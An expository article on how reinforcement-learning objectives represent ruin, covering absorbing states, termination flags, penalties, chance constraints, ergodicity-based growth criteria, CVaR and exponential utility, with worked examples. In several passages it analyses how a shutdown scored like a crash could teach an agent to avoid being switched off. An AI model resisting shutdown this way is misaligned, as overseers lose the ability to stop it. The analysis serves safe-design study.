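# Ruin penalties: do they make goal-directed agents cautious, or averse to being shut down?

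## What counts as ruin, and how can an agent's objective represent it?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. Some mistakes leave the agent no second try, such as when a trading program goes bankrupt or a robot falls off a roof. To make the agent cautious, designers often use a ruin penalty, a large negative reward that the agent receives on entering a failure it can never leave. But an agent's run can also end because a person switches it off, and the objective may score that event much like a failure. The agent might then learn to avoid being switched off too, depending on how the designer wrote the objective.

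### The decision process

Most work on the question uses one mathematical model, the Markov decision process. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), sets it out. Time runs in steps. At each step the agent observes a state and picks an action, and the environment responds with a reward (a single number) and a new state. Chance may enter, but the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. That is what "Markov" means here. A policy is the rule by which the agent picks actions. The return is the sum of the rewards to come, and a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, usually shrinks each reward for every further step of delay:

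G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state. The Bellman equation expresses this value recursively, as the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state.

Some tasks break into separate runs, or episodes, and others go on indefinitely. Sutton and Barto's chapter covers both with one formula by treating the end of an episode as entry into an absorbing state, which leads only back to itself and gives zero reward forever. A won game and a lost game can then finish in the same terminal state and differ only in the reward received on entering it.

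Ruin is entry into an absorbing state that the designer counts as a failure. The textbook's can-collecting robot receives −3 if its battery runs flat, but this isn't ruin, because someone rescues and recharges the robot and it carries on. Finishing a job isn't ruin either, because it is absorbing but not a failure. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2011) separates error states, where control ends badly, from other terminal states, and defines the risk of a state as the probability that a run from there ends in an error state. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) ties error states to damage or injury, whether to the agent or to anything else. In medicine, the error state can be the patient's death, which is one of the cases in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*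 (2025).

A failure can become unavoidable before it happens. A car, for example, may be travelling too fast to stop before it reaches a pedestrian. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, call a state irrecoverable if every possible sequence of actions from it leads to a safety violation. To prevent the collision, an agent has to learn to slow down before it enters such a state.

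The running example from here on is an inspection drone that can fly a high path or a low path. The high path earns 1 per step at no risk. The drone sees more on the low path and earns 3 per step, but each step carries a 1% chance of a crash that ends the run. The discount factor is 0.99, so the high path is worth 100.

### Four endings and one flag

Four events can end the drone's run. It can crash (ruin), its operator can order it to land (shutdown), it can finish the inspection (task completion), or it can run out of time (a time limit).

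Some researchers model the operator as a separate part of the problem. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022) adds an outside observer who totals the penalties for the agent's actions so far and becomes more likely to stop the episode as the total rises. The agent can observe the stops but not the total. In *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (2025), a human can take over for a fixed number of steps, and the model counts the penalty for a takeover separately from the task reward.

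Ordinary training code has been much cruder. Gym, a standard library of training environments, for years reported the end of an episode with a single flag, "done". Most learning algorithms update their value estimates by bootstrapping, which means they add γ times their current estimate for the next state to the reward just received. At a true ending there is no next state, so the algorithm uses zero for that estimate. Suppose the drone is cruising on the high path when a training time limit cuts the episode off. The correct target for its last step is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. Code that treats "done" as a true ending computes a target of 1, as if the drone had crashed.

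According to *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, a post by the Farama Foundation, which maintains Gym's successor, most users had mistakenly treated the two cases as identical. Of the top four search results for tutorials on one popular algorithm in July 2022, only one handled them correctly. Version 0.26 of Gym therefore split the flag into "terminated", for endings that belong to the task, and "truncated", for endings imposed from outside it.

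Whether a time limit counts as a real ending depends on the task. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) distinguish tasks that last a fixed time from tasks of indefinite length that a designer splits into episodes to vary the training. In a fixed-length task, the limit is a real ending, and the agent needs to observe how much time remains. In an indefinite one, the algorithm should keep bootstrapping past the cut. Given a real deadline and a view of the clock, a simulated one-legged robot learned to throw itself forward at the last moment, gaining distance because the resulting fall no longer reduced its reward. When trained instead on 200-step episodes with bootstrapping at each cut, it learned to hop for at least a million steps.

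Splitting the "done" flag into termination and truncation separates time limits from other endings. But the Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* lists task success, task failure and a robot falling down as examples of termination, so ruin and a finished job still share a flag. An operator's shutdown could count as either termination or truncation, depending on whether the designer modelled the operator as part of the environment.

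That bookkeeping determines which endings are penalised. Isaac Lab, a current toolkit for training robots in simulation, includes a ready-made penalty term for episodes that end early (*Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.rewards*). By default, the penalty applies to every termination condition except time-outs, though a designer can instead name the conditions to penalise. A designer who adds "operator pressed stop" as a termination condition and keeps the default gives shutdown the same penalty as a crash, perhaps without noticing.

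### Three ways to write ruin into the objective

In one of the oldest exercises in the field, an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Designers can give the agent a reward of 1 for every step the pole stays up, which makes a fall implicitly bad because the agent loses all later rewards. Or they can give no reward for staying up and an explicit penalty of −1 for the fall. The Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* has a setting for choosing between them.

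The drone's objective can combine the two. Suppose it always flies low, earning r per step with crash probability p, and call the value of doing so V. It collects r now. One step later it is still flying with probability 1 − p, and since nothing about its situation has changed, its prospects are worth V again. With probability p it has crashed, and it receives the penalty −C once and nothing afterwards. Both possibilities lie one step ahead, so γ multiplies them:

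V = r + γ[(1 − p)V − pC]

Collecting the terms in V gives

V = (r − γpC) / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

If C is zero, ruin matters only because the agent loses its future rewards. The low path is then worth 3/(1 − 0.9801), or about 150.8, and the high path is worth 100, so the best policy is to fly low.

The drone's objective is well formed and accounts for the crash. A low path with no danger would be worth 300, and the chance of losing all later reward removes about half of that. The remaining half is still more than the safe option is worth, so the optimal policy is to take the low path. There, the drone has about a 37% chance of surviving 100 steps and about a 5% chance of surviving 300. If it never stops flying, it crashes with probability 1.

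The implicit loss also depends on what else the designer rewards. It is only as large as the future reward it cancels, which is why the one-legged robot dived when no future reward was left. Many simulated walking tasks give a constant "alive bonus" for every step before a fall. Thomas and colleagues removed it from their experiments because it already encodes the safety goal in the task reward. Where the reward per step is negative, as in a maze that subtracts 1 for every move, an early ending with no penalty is a gain for the agent.

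An explicit penalty lets the designer set how much ruin counts against the agent separately from the reward for the task. Papers differ in how they apply it. In *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021), the penalty applies once, when the agent enters the failure set, and C in the drone's equation follows that convention. Thomas and colleagues apply their C at every step from then on, which is equivalent to a single penalty of C/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 the two differ by a factor of 100, so a reported penalty of 10 is nearly useless unless the paper also states which convention it uses.

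Geibel and Wysotzki object to the explicit penalty for other reasons. A large negative reward will generally steer the agent away from error states, but the designer still doesn't know how likely ruin remains. They also doubt that some losses belong on the same scale as the task's return. A chemical plant's return is its yield, and they think it inappropriate to treat an explosion that might kill people as a deduction from yield. They propose a constraint instead, under which the agent maximises the return among policies whose probability of ruin stays below a threshold ω.

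One way to represent ruin is to assign a separate, undiscounted cost of 1 when the agent enters an error state and 0 otherwise. Because an absorbing failure can happen only once, the total cost of a run is either 1 or 0, and its expected value is exactly the probability of ruin.

Geibel and Wysotzki tested the constraint on a six-by-six grid with error squares along two edges and two goals worth 1 each, one of them next to the error squares. Moves went astray 21% of the time. Entering an error square ended the episode but carried no other penalty. The policy that maximised return scored 0.46 on average, but its probability of ruin exceeded the cap of 0.13 when it started from either of two squares. The policy that minimised risk stayed under the cap from every starting square and scored 0.442. Their algorithm then found a policy between the two that also met the cap from every square. On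 this grid, ending the episode deterred the agent from entering error squares, but not enough to meet a fairly loose limit on risk.

For the drone, any lifetime cap below 100% on the chance of a crash rules out flying low indefinitely. With a cap of 10%, a fixed plan could include ten steps on the low path (a 9.6% chance of a crash) but not eleven.

A safety probability is easier to specify than to train on. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define safety as staying within a safe region for a whole episode with at least a chosen probability. Training directly on that constraint tended to stall learning, possibly because its signal is so sparse. In their experiments they instead constrained a cost summed over unsafe steps. This is stricter because, apart from a small error due to discounting, any policy that satisfies it also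 satisfies the probability constraint, but the reverse doesn't hold. In simulation, they compared this approach with a standard algorithm that penalised the drone for coming too close to obstacles and added a terminal penalty for collisions. The drone trained with penalties was less safe but earned a higher return, and raising the penalties made training unstable. The drone trained with the constraint had few violations at a similar task return, and its policy then avoided moving obstacles on a real Crazyflie, a palm-sized quadcopter. Careful tuning might have made the penalties work, so the comparison is better evidence of how easily each objective trains than of which is right.

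Penalties and constraints are also more closely related than the argument about explosions suggests. To find a policy that meets the cap, Geibel and Wysotzki maximise ξ times the value minus the risk, and raise ξ until the risk reaches the limit. If the risk is discounted at the same rate as the reward, this objective has the same optimal policies as the original reward with a penalty of 1/ξ for entering an error state, so a designer who sets a cap is letting the algorithm search for the penalty.

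Raising C lowers the value of the low path and leaves the value of the high path at 100, so at some setting the drone's best policy switches from the low path to the high one. But the equation represents a crash only as an event with probability p, after which reward stops and the drone receives −C. An operator's stop can fit the same description, so raising C may affect more than the choice of path.

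## Does the possibility of ruin call for something other than maximising expected reward?

With no ruin penalty, the drone's best policy was to fly low until it crashed. A designer can add one, but some researchers think the underlying problem is the use of expected values. An expected return is an average over all the runs an agent might have, weighted by their probabilities. The agent will have only one run, and these researchers want an objective that makes it do well in that run.

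Their argument comes from ergodicity economics, a research programme that the physicist Ole Peters started. Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, set out its main ideas using bets for money. They call a quantity ergodic if its expected value stays constant and a single player's average over time converges to that value. Wealth usually isn't ergodic, so its expected value can be a poor guide to what happens to any one player.

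### A bet that gains on average and loses over time

Suppose a player starts with $100 and bets all their money on a fair coin each round. Heads raises their wealth by 50% and tails cuts it by 40%. The expected gain is 5% a round, so the mean wealth of a very large number of players grows by 5% a round.

After two rounds, the four equally likely outcomes are $225, $90, $90 and $36. Their mean is $110.25, but three of the four leave the player with less than $100. Over many rounds, about half the tosses come up heads. One head and one tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% a round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949). After 1,000 rounds, expected wealth is about $10²³ and median wealth is about $10⁻²¹.

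A player needs at least 558 heads in 1,000 tosses to come out ahead, and the chance of that is about 1 in 7,000. Almost all of the mean comes from runs with around 714 heads, which are so rare that no simulation would ever contain one.

The gap between the mean and the typical result comes from compounding. If each win added $50 and each loss took $40, whatever the player's wealth, one player's average gain would settle at the expected $5 a round. Peters and Gell-Mann conclude that nobody can evaluate a bet without knowing how its results combine over repeated rounds. They recommend maximising the expected change in wealth when gains and losses add up, and the expected change in the logarithm of wealth when they multiply. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the expected change in log wealth is the growth rate that one player will see in the long run.

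Now let the player choose what fraction f of current wealth to stake. Heads multiplies wealth by 1 + 0.5f and tails by 1 − 0.4f, so the expected change in log wealth per round is

g(f) = ½ ln(1 + 0.5f) + ½ ln(1 − 0.4f) = ½ ln(1 + 0.1f − 0.2f²).

The expression inside the last logarithm is largest when 0.1 − 0.4f = 0, which gives f = 0.25. Staking a quarter of one's wealth every time gives a growth factor of √1.0125, or about 0.6% a round. The typical player's wealth stops growing at f = 0.5 and shrinks above that. But expected wealth grows by 5% × f a round, so someone who maximises it stakes everything. Gamblers call the rule of maximising expected log wealth the Kelly criterion, after John Kelly, who published it in 1956.

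### Training an agent on growth

Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to rewards in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*. They call a reward process ergodic if, at every time step, the average reward over infinitely many runs equals the average over time within any single run. A weaker definition requires the two averages to match only in the long run. They use the coin toss to argue that standard algorithms go wrong when rewards aren't ergodic.

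The evidence comes from an earlier experiment in *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on the game with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The agent chose its stake in each round and was rewarded with the change in its wealth. After 100,000 training episodes, they ran the learned policy 100 times for 1,000 rounds each. Wealth in the median run fell from 100 to 0.00025, although the mean across runs was 115.

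The policy did badly in a typical run, but it did not obviously fail to maximise the expected return. Over a million runs of the same policy, the mean rose to about 48,000 because a few runs had enormous wins. Baumann points out in *An ergodicity perspective on reinforcement learning* that more training episodes make the problem worse, since the agent sees more of these rare wins and learns to bet heavily. Training on 1,000 episodes of 10,000 tosses, instead of 10,000 episodes of 100, produced a policy that made money in typical runs, but it did so because the agent saw too few lucky runs to estimate its expected return properly.

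Changing the reward is a more direct remedy. When the 2023 experimenters rewarded PPO for the change in the logarithm of its wealth, the median result rose to 5,645. This was still well short of the best policy, since always staking a quarter of its wealth would have given a median of about 50,000. When they used an exponential utility, a common way to make agents risk-averse, the agent bet nothing.

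The logarithm suits the coin toss because each gain or loss is proportional to current wealth. In most tasks the designer doesn't know such a rule in advance, so Baumann and colleagues also developed a method that learns a transformation from data. It estimates how the typical size of a reward varies with the total collected so far, then rescales the total so that rewards have about the same spread at every level of the total. In the coin toss, the method gave a median of 17,517.

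They also tried the transformation on two standard control tasks, changing the physics between training and testing. When they lengthened the pole in the cart-and-pole task, agents trained with the transformation did slightly better than ordinary ones. When they lengthened one link of a jointed arm that tracks a target, only agents trained with the transformation still worked. These tests, with five runs for each algorithm, measured robustness to altered physics, so they provide little evidence about ruin. Balancing the pole also earns the same reward at every step, so a transformation of this kind has little to correct.

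Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, put an estimate of growth directly into the objective:

(1 − λ) × expected return + λ × estimated growth.

The weight λ runs from 0, which is ordinary reinforcement learning, to 1. When rewards compound, the geometric mean of the growth factors gives the long-run growth, as √(1.5 × 0.6) did for the coin toss. Ordinary rewards can be negative, so Sheng and Baumann use a modified version. They add up the rewards over a window of N steps, take the Nth root of the size of the total, and restore its sign. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, every non-zero λ they tried beat a conventional algorithm that learns from several steps at a time, and in cart-pole most values did.

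Better long-run growth may not explain these results. The windows were two steps long in Lunar Lander and five in cart-pole. With a two-step window, a total of −100 counts as −10 and a total of −4 counts as −2, so the estimate shrinks a large crash penalty relative to small losses. The theory also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes ruin.

Baumann and colleagues (2026) describe one more remedy, which is to keep the rewards the same but have the agent face the same gamble many times within each training episode. They acknowledge that researchers have tried all three approaches only in fairly simple environments, and that nobody has yet worked out how discounting fits in.

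### Compounding losses and absorbing ruin

The coin-toss player never reaches ruin, because each tail leaves 60% of the player's wealth and a long enough streak of heads would win back the losses. The drone cannot recover from a crash. Peters and Gell-Mann note that a compounding bet also becomes impossible to recover from if one of its outcomes takes the player's entire wealth, because nothing can grow from zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a player who maximises expected log wealth refuses any bet that might lose everything, however small the chance of ruin and however large the prize.

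This amounts to an infinite ruin penalty. It works for a gambler, who can always hold some money back, but a real drone can't fly without some chance of crashing. If every available action risks ruin, they all score minus infinity, and the criterion gives no reason to prefer a one-in-a-million risk to a one-in-ten risk. Averaging reward over an endless run has a similar defect, because any constant chance of a crash per step, large or tiny, eventually brings the average down to zero.

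Russian roulette is the usual example of how ruin breaks ergodicity. If many people play one round each, about a sixth of them die, but one person who keeps playing is certain to die. Baumann and colleagues (2026) give a version with a delivery robot that earns 100 points for each delivery and loses 1 point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but passes through a crowd, with a 1% chance on each trip that someone destroys the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points a trip and the safe one 80, but a robot that always takes the direct route will almost surely be destroyed eventually and earn nothing more.

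The example is a good argument against judging a policy by its average per trip. It is a weaker argument against expected reward, because the usual objective covers the whole run. If a destroyed robot scores zero for its last trip, the direct route is worth 0.99 × 90 = 89.1 points for each trip the robot starts. Over n trips the expected total is

89.1 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99ⁿ⁻¹) = 8,910 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ).

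This never exceeds 8,910, while the safe route earns 4 points per step without limit. The direct route is slightly ahead over 1,880 steps, by 7,563 points to 7,520, but behind over 1,900 steps, by 7,590 to 7,600. If the robot has to pick one route for good, it therefore maximises its expected total by taking the safe route for any horizon beyond about 1,900 steps. With discounting, and rewards paid on delivery, the robot switches to the safe route at a discount factor of about 0.9992.

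The robot's rewards don't fit even the weaker definition of non-ergodic. If every robot always takes the direct route, the average reward across robots and each robot's own average over time both fall towards zero as the crowd destroys them. The two averages agree in the long run, even though the route is a bad one.

Baumann and colleagues also consider average-reward reinforcement learning, which maximises the expected reward per step over an endless run. They reject it because it would still stake everything in the coin toss. But it gives the answer they want for the delivery robot, since the direct route averages 0 points per step in the long run and the safe route averages 4. The case against expected values is therefore much stronger for rewards that compound than for ordinary rewards that stop at ruin.

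The drone's preference for the low path also depends on how heavily its objective discounts future reward. With no penalty, the high path becomes better once the discount factor exceeds about 0.995.

But a longer horizon doesn't guarantee safety. Suppose the drone has a known deadline 1,000 steps away and no discounting. At each step, the low path earns 2 points more than the high path but reduces expected future reward by 1%, so flying low is worthwhile whenever that future reward is below 200. The best plan is to fly high for the first 890 steps and low for the last 110, when the drone has little future reward left to lose. This gives about a two-thirds chance of a crash before the deadline. If the crash is bad in itself, perhaps because it could injure someone, the designer still needs an explicit penalty or a constraint.

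### What the economists object to

Economists were arguing about growth maximisation long before Peters. Their standard account of choice under risk is expected utility theory. It represents a person's preferences with a utility function, which assigns a value to each amount of wealth. The person picks the option with the highest expected utility. If each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, the function is concave and the person is risk-averse. The logarithm is one such function.

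Toda (2023), in *‘Ergodicity Economics’ is Pseudoscience*, credits the economist Paul Samuelson, writing in the 1970s, with the objection that maximising growth agrees with maximising expected utility only if utility is logarithmic. Toda's example is an investor dividing money between shares and a safe asset. Under a common family of utility functions, the best proportion of shares is the growth-optimal proportion divided by the investor's coefficient of risk aversion. An investor with logarithmic utility has a coefficient of 1 and should hold the growth-optimal proportion, while an investor with a coefficient of 2 should hold half as much in shares.

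In the coin toss, the best stake depends on the player's utility function. A player whose utility equals wealth stakes everything in each round. With logarithmic utility the best stake is a quarter of the player's wealth. With square-root utility it is half, at which the typical player's wealth doesn't grow. Expected utility theory allows all three choices, because the players differ in how much they value the very large fortunes that a few lucky runs would bring. Peters and Gell-Mann think that an individual should maximise growth over time, which makes a quarter the right stake for everyone in this game. They disagree with expected utility theory about whether an outcome should count in proportion to its probability even when the player will almost surely never see it.

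Concave utility can handle absorbing losses too. *exploring ergodicity in the context of longtermism*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers a bet that doubles a player's wealth with probability 51% and otherwise takes all of it. Each bet raises expected wealth by 2%, but a player who keeps accepting has about a 0.1% chance of surviving ten rounds. With square-root utility and a starting wealth of 1, accepting gives an expected utility of 0.72 and declining gives 1, so the player declines the first bet. Because the square root of zero is finite, this player can still compare a small risk of ruin with a large one, unlike a player with logarithmic utility.

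Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, argue that expected utility doesn't depend on averaging over parallel worlds. They say it weights possible outcomes by their probabilities and applies to a single decision by one person. They also offer a case in which maximising growth gives a terrible answer. A person with $10,000 faces three rounds of one of two processes. Process A always divides wealth by 1,000 each round, leaving a fraction of a cent. Process B multiplies wealth by 10 with probability 99.99% and divides it by 10^200,000 with probability 0.01%. More than 99.9% of the time, B leaves the person with $10 million. Yet the average change in the base-10 logarithm of wealth is −3 per round for A and about −19 for B, so A has the higher growth rate.

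The numbers are absurd, but designers could run into the same problem with a ruin penalty. A large enough loss, however unlikely, outweighs everything else in the expected reward, and the policy that maximises it becomes one that almost everybody would reject. The growth rate describes what happens to B over a very long run, but this run lasts three rounds. Peters and Gell-Mann did not develop their methods for one-off bets, which they consider an ill-conceived setting because any bet affects what the player can do afterwards.

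Peters and Adamou (*The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, 2018) answer the charge that they have merely rediscovered logarithmic utility. They reinterpret the utility function as the transformation that makes changes in wealth ergodic, so it depends on how wealth grows, not on a person's tastes. Ford and Kay (*The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, 2023) call the result traditional growth optimisation with a new metaphysical justification, and argue that no general theory of decisions can leave out psychology. Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues (*Reply*, 2023) say that Ford and Kay have misread the model as applying only where no measurable uncertainty remains. They also cite laboratory experiments in which the model's predictions differ from those of expected utility theory.

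Those experiments are disputed. In an early one, participants made 312 choices and the experimenters paid out on ten of them, picked at random. Doctor and colleagues object that the analysis treated each choice as though it were the only one. Even a clear result about people wouldn't settle what an artificial agent should maximise, since its designer chooses the objective. For an agent that reinvests its gains, such as a trading program, the Kelly criterion is a sensible choice if the designer cares about the typical run. The drone doesn't reinvest its rewards, which add up until it crashes. For additive rewards, Peters and Gell-Mann themselves recommend maximising the expected change, which is close to what the drone was already doing.

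A growth criterion also doesn't determine which endings count as ruin. If a designer represented shutdown as a fall to zero wealth, an agent following the logarithmic rule would give up any amount of reward to avoid the slightest chance of being switched off.

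## How do risk constraints and risk-sensitive objectives treat ruin?

An agent that maximises expected log wealth refuses any chance of losing everything, while an agent that maximises expected return may accept a large chance of ruin. Other proposed criteria either limit the probability of ruin directly or give bad returns more weight than their probabilities alone would.

Suppose an agent must choose between two policies. Policy A returns 100 with probability 0.99 and −1,000, which represents ruin, with probability 0.01. Policy B returns 80 for certain. A's mean return is 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 89, so an agent that maximises mean return picks A.

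### Limiting the probability of ruin

Researchers call a cap ω on the probability of ruin a chance constraint:

maximise E[G] subject to P(ruin) ≤ ω.

Geibel and Wysotzki (2005) measured risk as the probability of ruin because the variance of the return, which many researchers had used, could fail to reflect the danger. They found that a policy that runs into the error states as fast as possible can have no more variance than one that reaches the goals as fast as possible.

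Both policies meet a cap of 2%, so the agent takes A for its higher mean. Only B meets a cap of 0.5%, but if the agent may randomise, it can do better than B by tossing a fair coin and following A on heads and B on tails. Its probability of ruin is then exactly 0.5%, and its mean return is 84.5. Constrained problems often have randomised optimal policies like this one. Geibel and Wysotzki excluded them, partly to keep the agent's behaviour predictable.

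A cap on the probability of failure has to cover the whole run, because a separate cap of 1% on each step would let a 100-step run fail up to 63% of the time. In Geibel and Wysotzki's main application, a controller regulates the flow out of a chemical feed tank. The probability that the tank's level and concentrations all stay within limits at every step must be at least a chosen value.

Replanning can cause the same trouble. Under a lifetime cap of 10%, the drone could spend ten steps on the low path. If it then replanned with a new 10% allowance, it could fly low for ten more, and so on until it crashed. To respect the original cap, the agent has to track how much of its allowance it has used.

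The constrained Markov decision process is a more general version, and the standard reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book of that name. The agent maximises its expected return while keeping the expected total of some other cost c below a limit d:

maximise E[G] subject to E[c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + …] ≤ d.

If the cost is 1 for entering ruin and 0 otherwise, this constraint is the same as the chance constraint. With other costs, the average may not distinguish frequent small harms from rare disasters. A limit of 0.02 injuries per run allows one injury in every 50 runs, but it also allows 100 injuries in one run out of every 5,000.

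Learning to respect a cap is a separate difficulty. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* points out that methods like Geibel and Wysotzki's estimate risk from experience, so the agent has to enter error states repeatedly before it can avoid them. This does little harm in a simulator, but a real drone would have to be replaced many times.

Under a lexicographic rule, the agent finds the policies with the lowest probability of ruin and picks the one with the highest return among them. Hausner developed the underlying utility theory in 1954, and Gábor and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning in 1998. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) states it as an axiom called Safety First, which says that any gamble with a positive probability of the unsafe outcome is worse than every gamble with none.

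Under this rule the agent picks B, and it would still pick B if B returned 1 instead of 80. Even if the risks were almost the same, with a probability of ruin of 1% for A and 0.9999% for B, the agent would choose B whatever the two policies earned. The return matters only when the risks are exactly equal, for instance when two routes carry no risk.

Unlike the logarithm, the lexicographic rule can still rank a smaller risk of ruin above a larger one when no option is safe. But this works only if the run is finite or the penalty for ruin is discounted. On an endless run with a constant risk per step, a reckless policy and a careful one both have a 100% chance of ruin, so the agent picks whichever earns more.

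Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, soften the rule with a tolerance, so their algorithm treats two actions as tied when their safety values are close enough. In their analysis, the safety lost over a run can add up to the tolerance divided by 1 − γ, which is 100 times the tolerance at γ = 0.99. They see an advantage over a cap because the designer needn't know beforehand how much safety is attainable. Without that knowledge, a designer might set a cap so low that no policy can meet it, or so high that it permits needless risk.

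### Giving bad returns more weight

Conditional value at risk, exponential utility and worst-case optimisation need no list of error states, because they depend only on the return.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the mean of the worst share α of outcomes. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, call it a gold standard in banking regulation. A formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev published in 2000 gives it as

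CVaR = max over y of { y − E[max(y − G, 0)] / α }.

The best y is the α-quantile, the return that marks off the worst share α. For policy A at the 5% level, the worst 5% of runs are the 1% that end in ruin and another 4% that return 100, so the quantile is 100. The CVaR is 100 − (0.01 × 1,100)/0.05 = −120. B's CVaR is 80, so the agent picks B.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) describes CVaR equivalently as the lowest mean that an opponent could produce by changing the probabilities, if the opponent may multiply each one by at most 1/α. At the 5% level, the opponent can multiply A's 1% chance of ruin by 20, raising it to 20%. The mean is then 0.2 × −1,000 + 0.8 × 100, which is again −120.

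CVaR can make the drone careful without any ruin penalty. If it always flies low, the worst 5% of its runs crash within about five steps and return about 9 on average. The high path returns 100 every time.

An agent that maximises CVaR may reverse its plan partway through. Suppose that 95% of runs return 200, and in the other 5% the agent has to choose between A and B. At the start, the worst 5% of outcomes are the runs in which it faces this choice. Their mean, which is the CVaR, is 89 if it plans to take A and 80 if it plans to take B, so it plans to take A. When it reaches the choice, it applies the same criterion to the outcomes that remain. The worst 5% of A's outcomes have a mean of −120, so it takes B. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) calls a policy time consistent if, at every stage, the rest of the policy is still optimal given everything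 that has happened. The plan to take A is not time consistent, because A is no longer optimal when the agent reaches the choice.

This makes CVaR hard to optimise one step at a time. In 2015 Chow and colleagues proposed a method that tracks a changing risk level alongside the state. Many later algorithms built on it before Hau and colleagues found counterexamples in 2023. Godbout and Durand traced the failure to the method's value estimates, which can exceed the policy's true CVaR and make the policy look safer than it is. They also constructed a decision process in which no single policy of this type is optimal at every starting risk level, and recommend training a separate policy for each level.

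Another approach applies CVaR afresh at every step to the value of what follows. For the drone at the 5% level, this treats the 1% chance of a crash as 20% on every step, which gives the low path a value of about 14. The agent no longer reverses its plans but, as Grand-Clément explains, its score can now depend on when rewards arrive as well as on the probability of each total return.

Training on CVaR also wastes data. The standard method runs the policy many times and updates it using only the worst share α of the runs, so at the 5% level it discards 95% of them (Luo and Delage, 2026, *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*). *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls one consequence "blindness to success", because the agent learns nothing from the runs that went well.

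Ruin can stop an agent from learning. The standard method weights each bad run by the difference between its return and the α-quantile. If 10% of an untrained agent's runs end in ruin and all of those return −1,000, the 5% quantile is also −1,000, so every weight is zero and the agent learns nothing from the batch.

Luo and Delage replace part of the objective with an average of the quantiles below α. This average equals CVaR but lets the algorithm learn step by step from every run. In their tests, the method needed much less data than the standard one and consistently outperformed the alternatives. The 2022 paper instead samples dangerous conditions more often and reaches risk levels as extreme as 1%, but this requires some control over the environment's randomness.

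Exponential utility weights every outcome by an exponential function of its return. Howard and Matheson introduced it to Markov decision processes in 1972. Put back on the scale of the original returns, the score is

U = −(1/β) ln E[exp(−βG)],

where a larger coefficient β means more risk aversion. As β approaches zero, U approaches the mean. With β = 0.0001, A is worth about 88 and the agent picks it. With β = 0.001 A is worth 80.2, almost the same as B, and with β = 0.01 it is worth about −540. At that last setting, the 1% chance of ruin contributes 99.8% of the expectation inside the logarithm.

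The agent's choice therefore depends heavily on β and on the units of reward. If the designer multiplied every return by 100 and kept β at 0.0001, the agent would switch from A to B. Under CVaR its choice would stay the same, because every CVaR would also be multiplied by 100. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) notes that exponential utility, unlike CVaR, is not a "coherent" risk measure. Coherence requires, among other things, that a measure scale in proportion to the returns.

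The exponential criterion has the compensating advantage of time consistency: according to *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025), some optimal policy remains optimal for every later part of the problem. Grand-Clément reports that, under fairly general assumptions, the only other criteria that are both time consistent and independent of the timing of rewards are the mean and the worst case, which are the two limits of the exponential criterion.

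Discounting complicates this because it shrinks the effective coefficient by a factor of γ at each step, as Naskar, Vivek and colleagues (2026) explain in *Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning*. At γ = 0.99, the coefficient halves every 69 steps. The drone's best policy without risk aversion is to fly low, so a drone that started on the high path would eventually come down. Porteus proposed an alternative in 1975 that keeps the coefficient fixed, but it can rank policies differently from the original criterion.

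In *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility*, Thoppe, Prashanth and colleagues (2026) apply Porteus's version to an example with two actions. The safe action gives no reward. The risky one gives a reward of 1 per step, with a 1% chance of entering an absorbing failure state where the reward is −10 per step. Ordinary expected return slightly favours the risky action, with a value of 0.917 against 0.826 for the safe one. With β = 0.1, the risky action is worth −47.59 and the safe one 0.

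Naskar and colleagues tested learning algorithms for the same criterion on a grid with a cliff along one edge. Their main algorithm learned the short route beside the cliff, like an ordinary agent, when the coefficient was very small, and learned to stay further away when it was 10. A fall subtracted 30 points but didn't end the episode, so the test shows sensitivity to a large loss, not to ruin as such.

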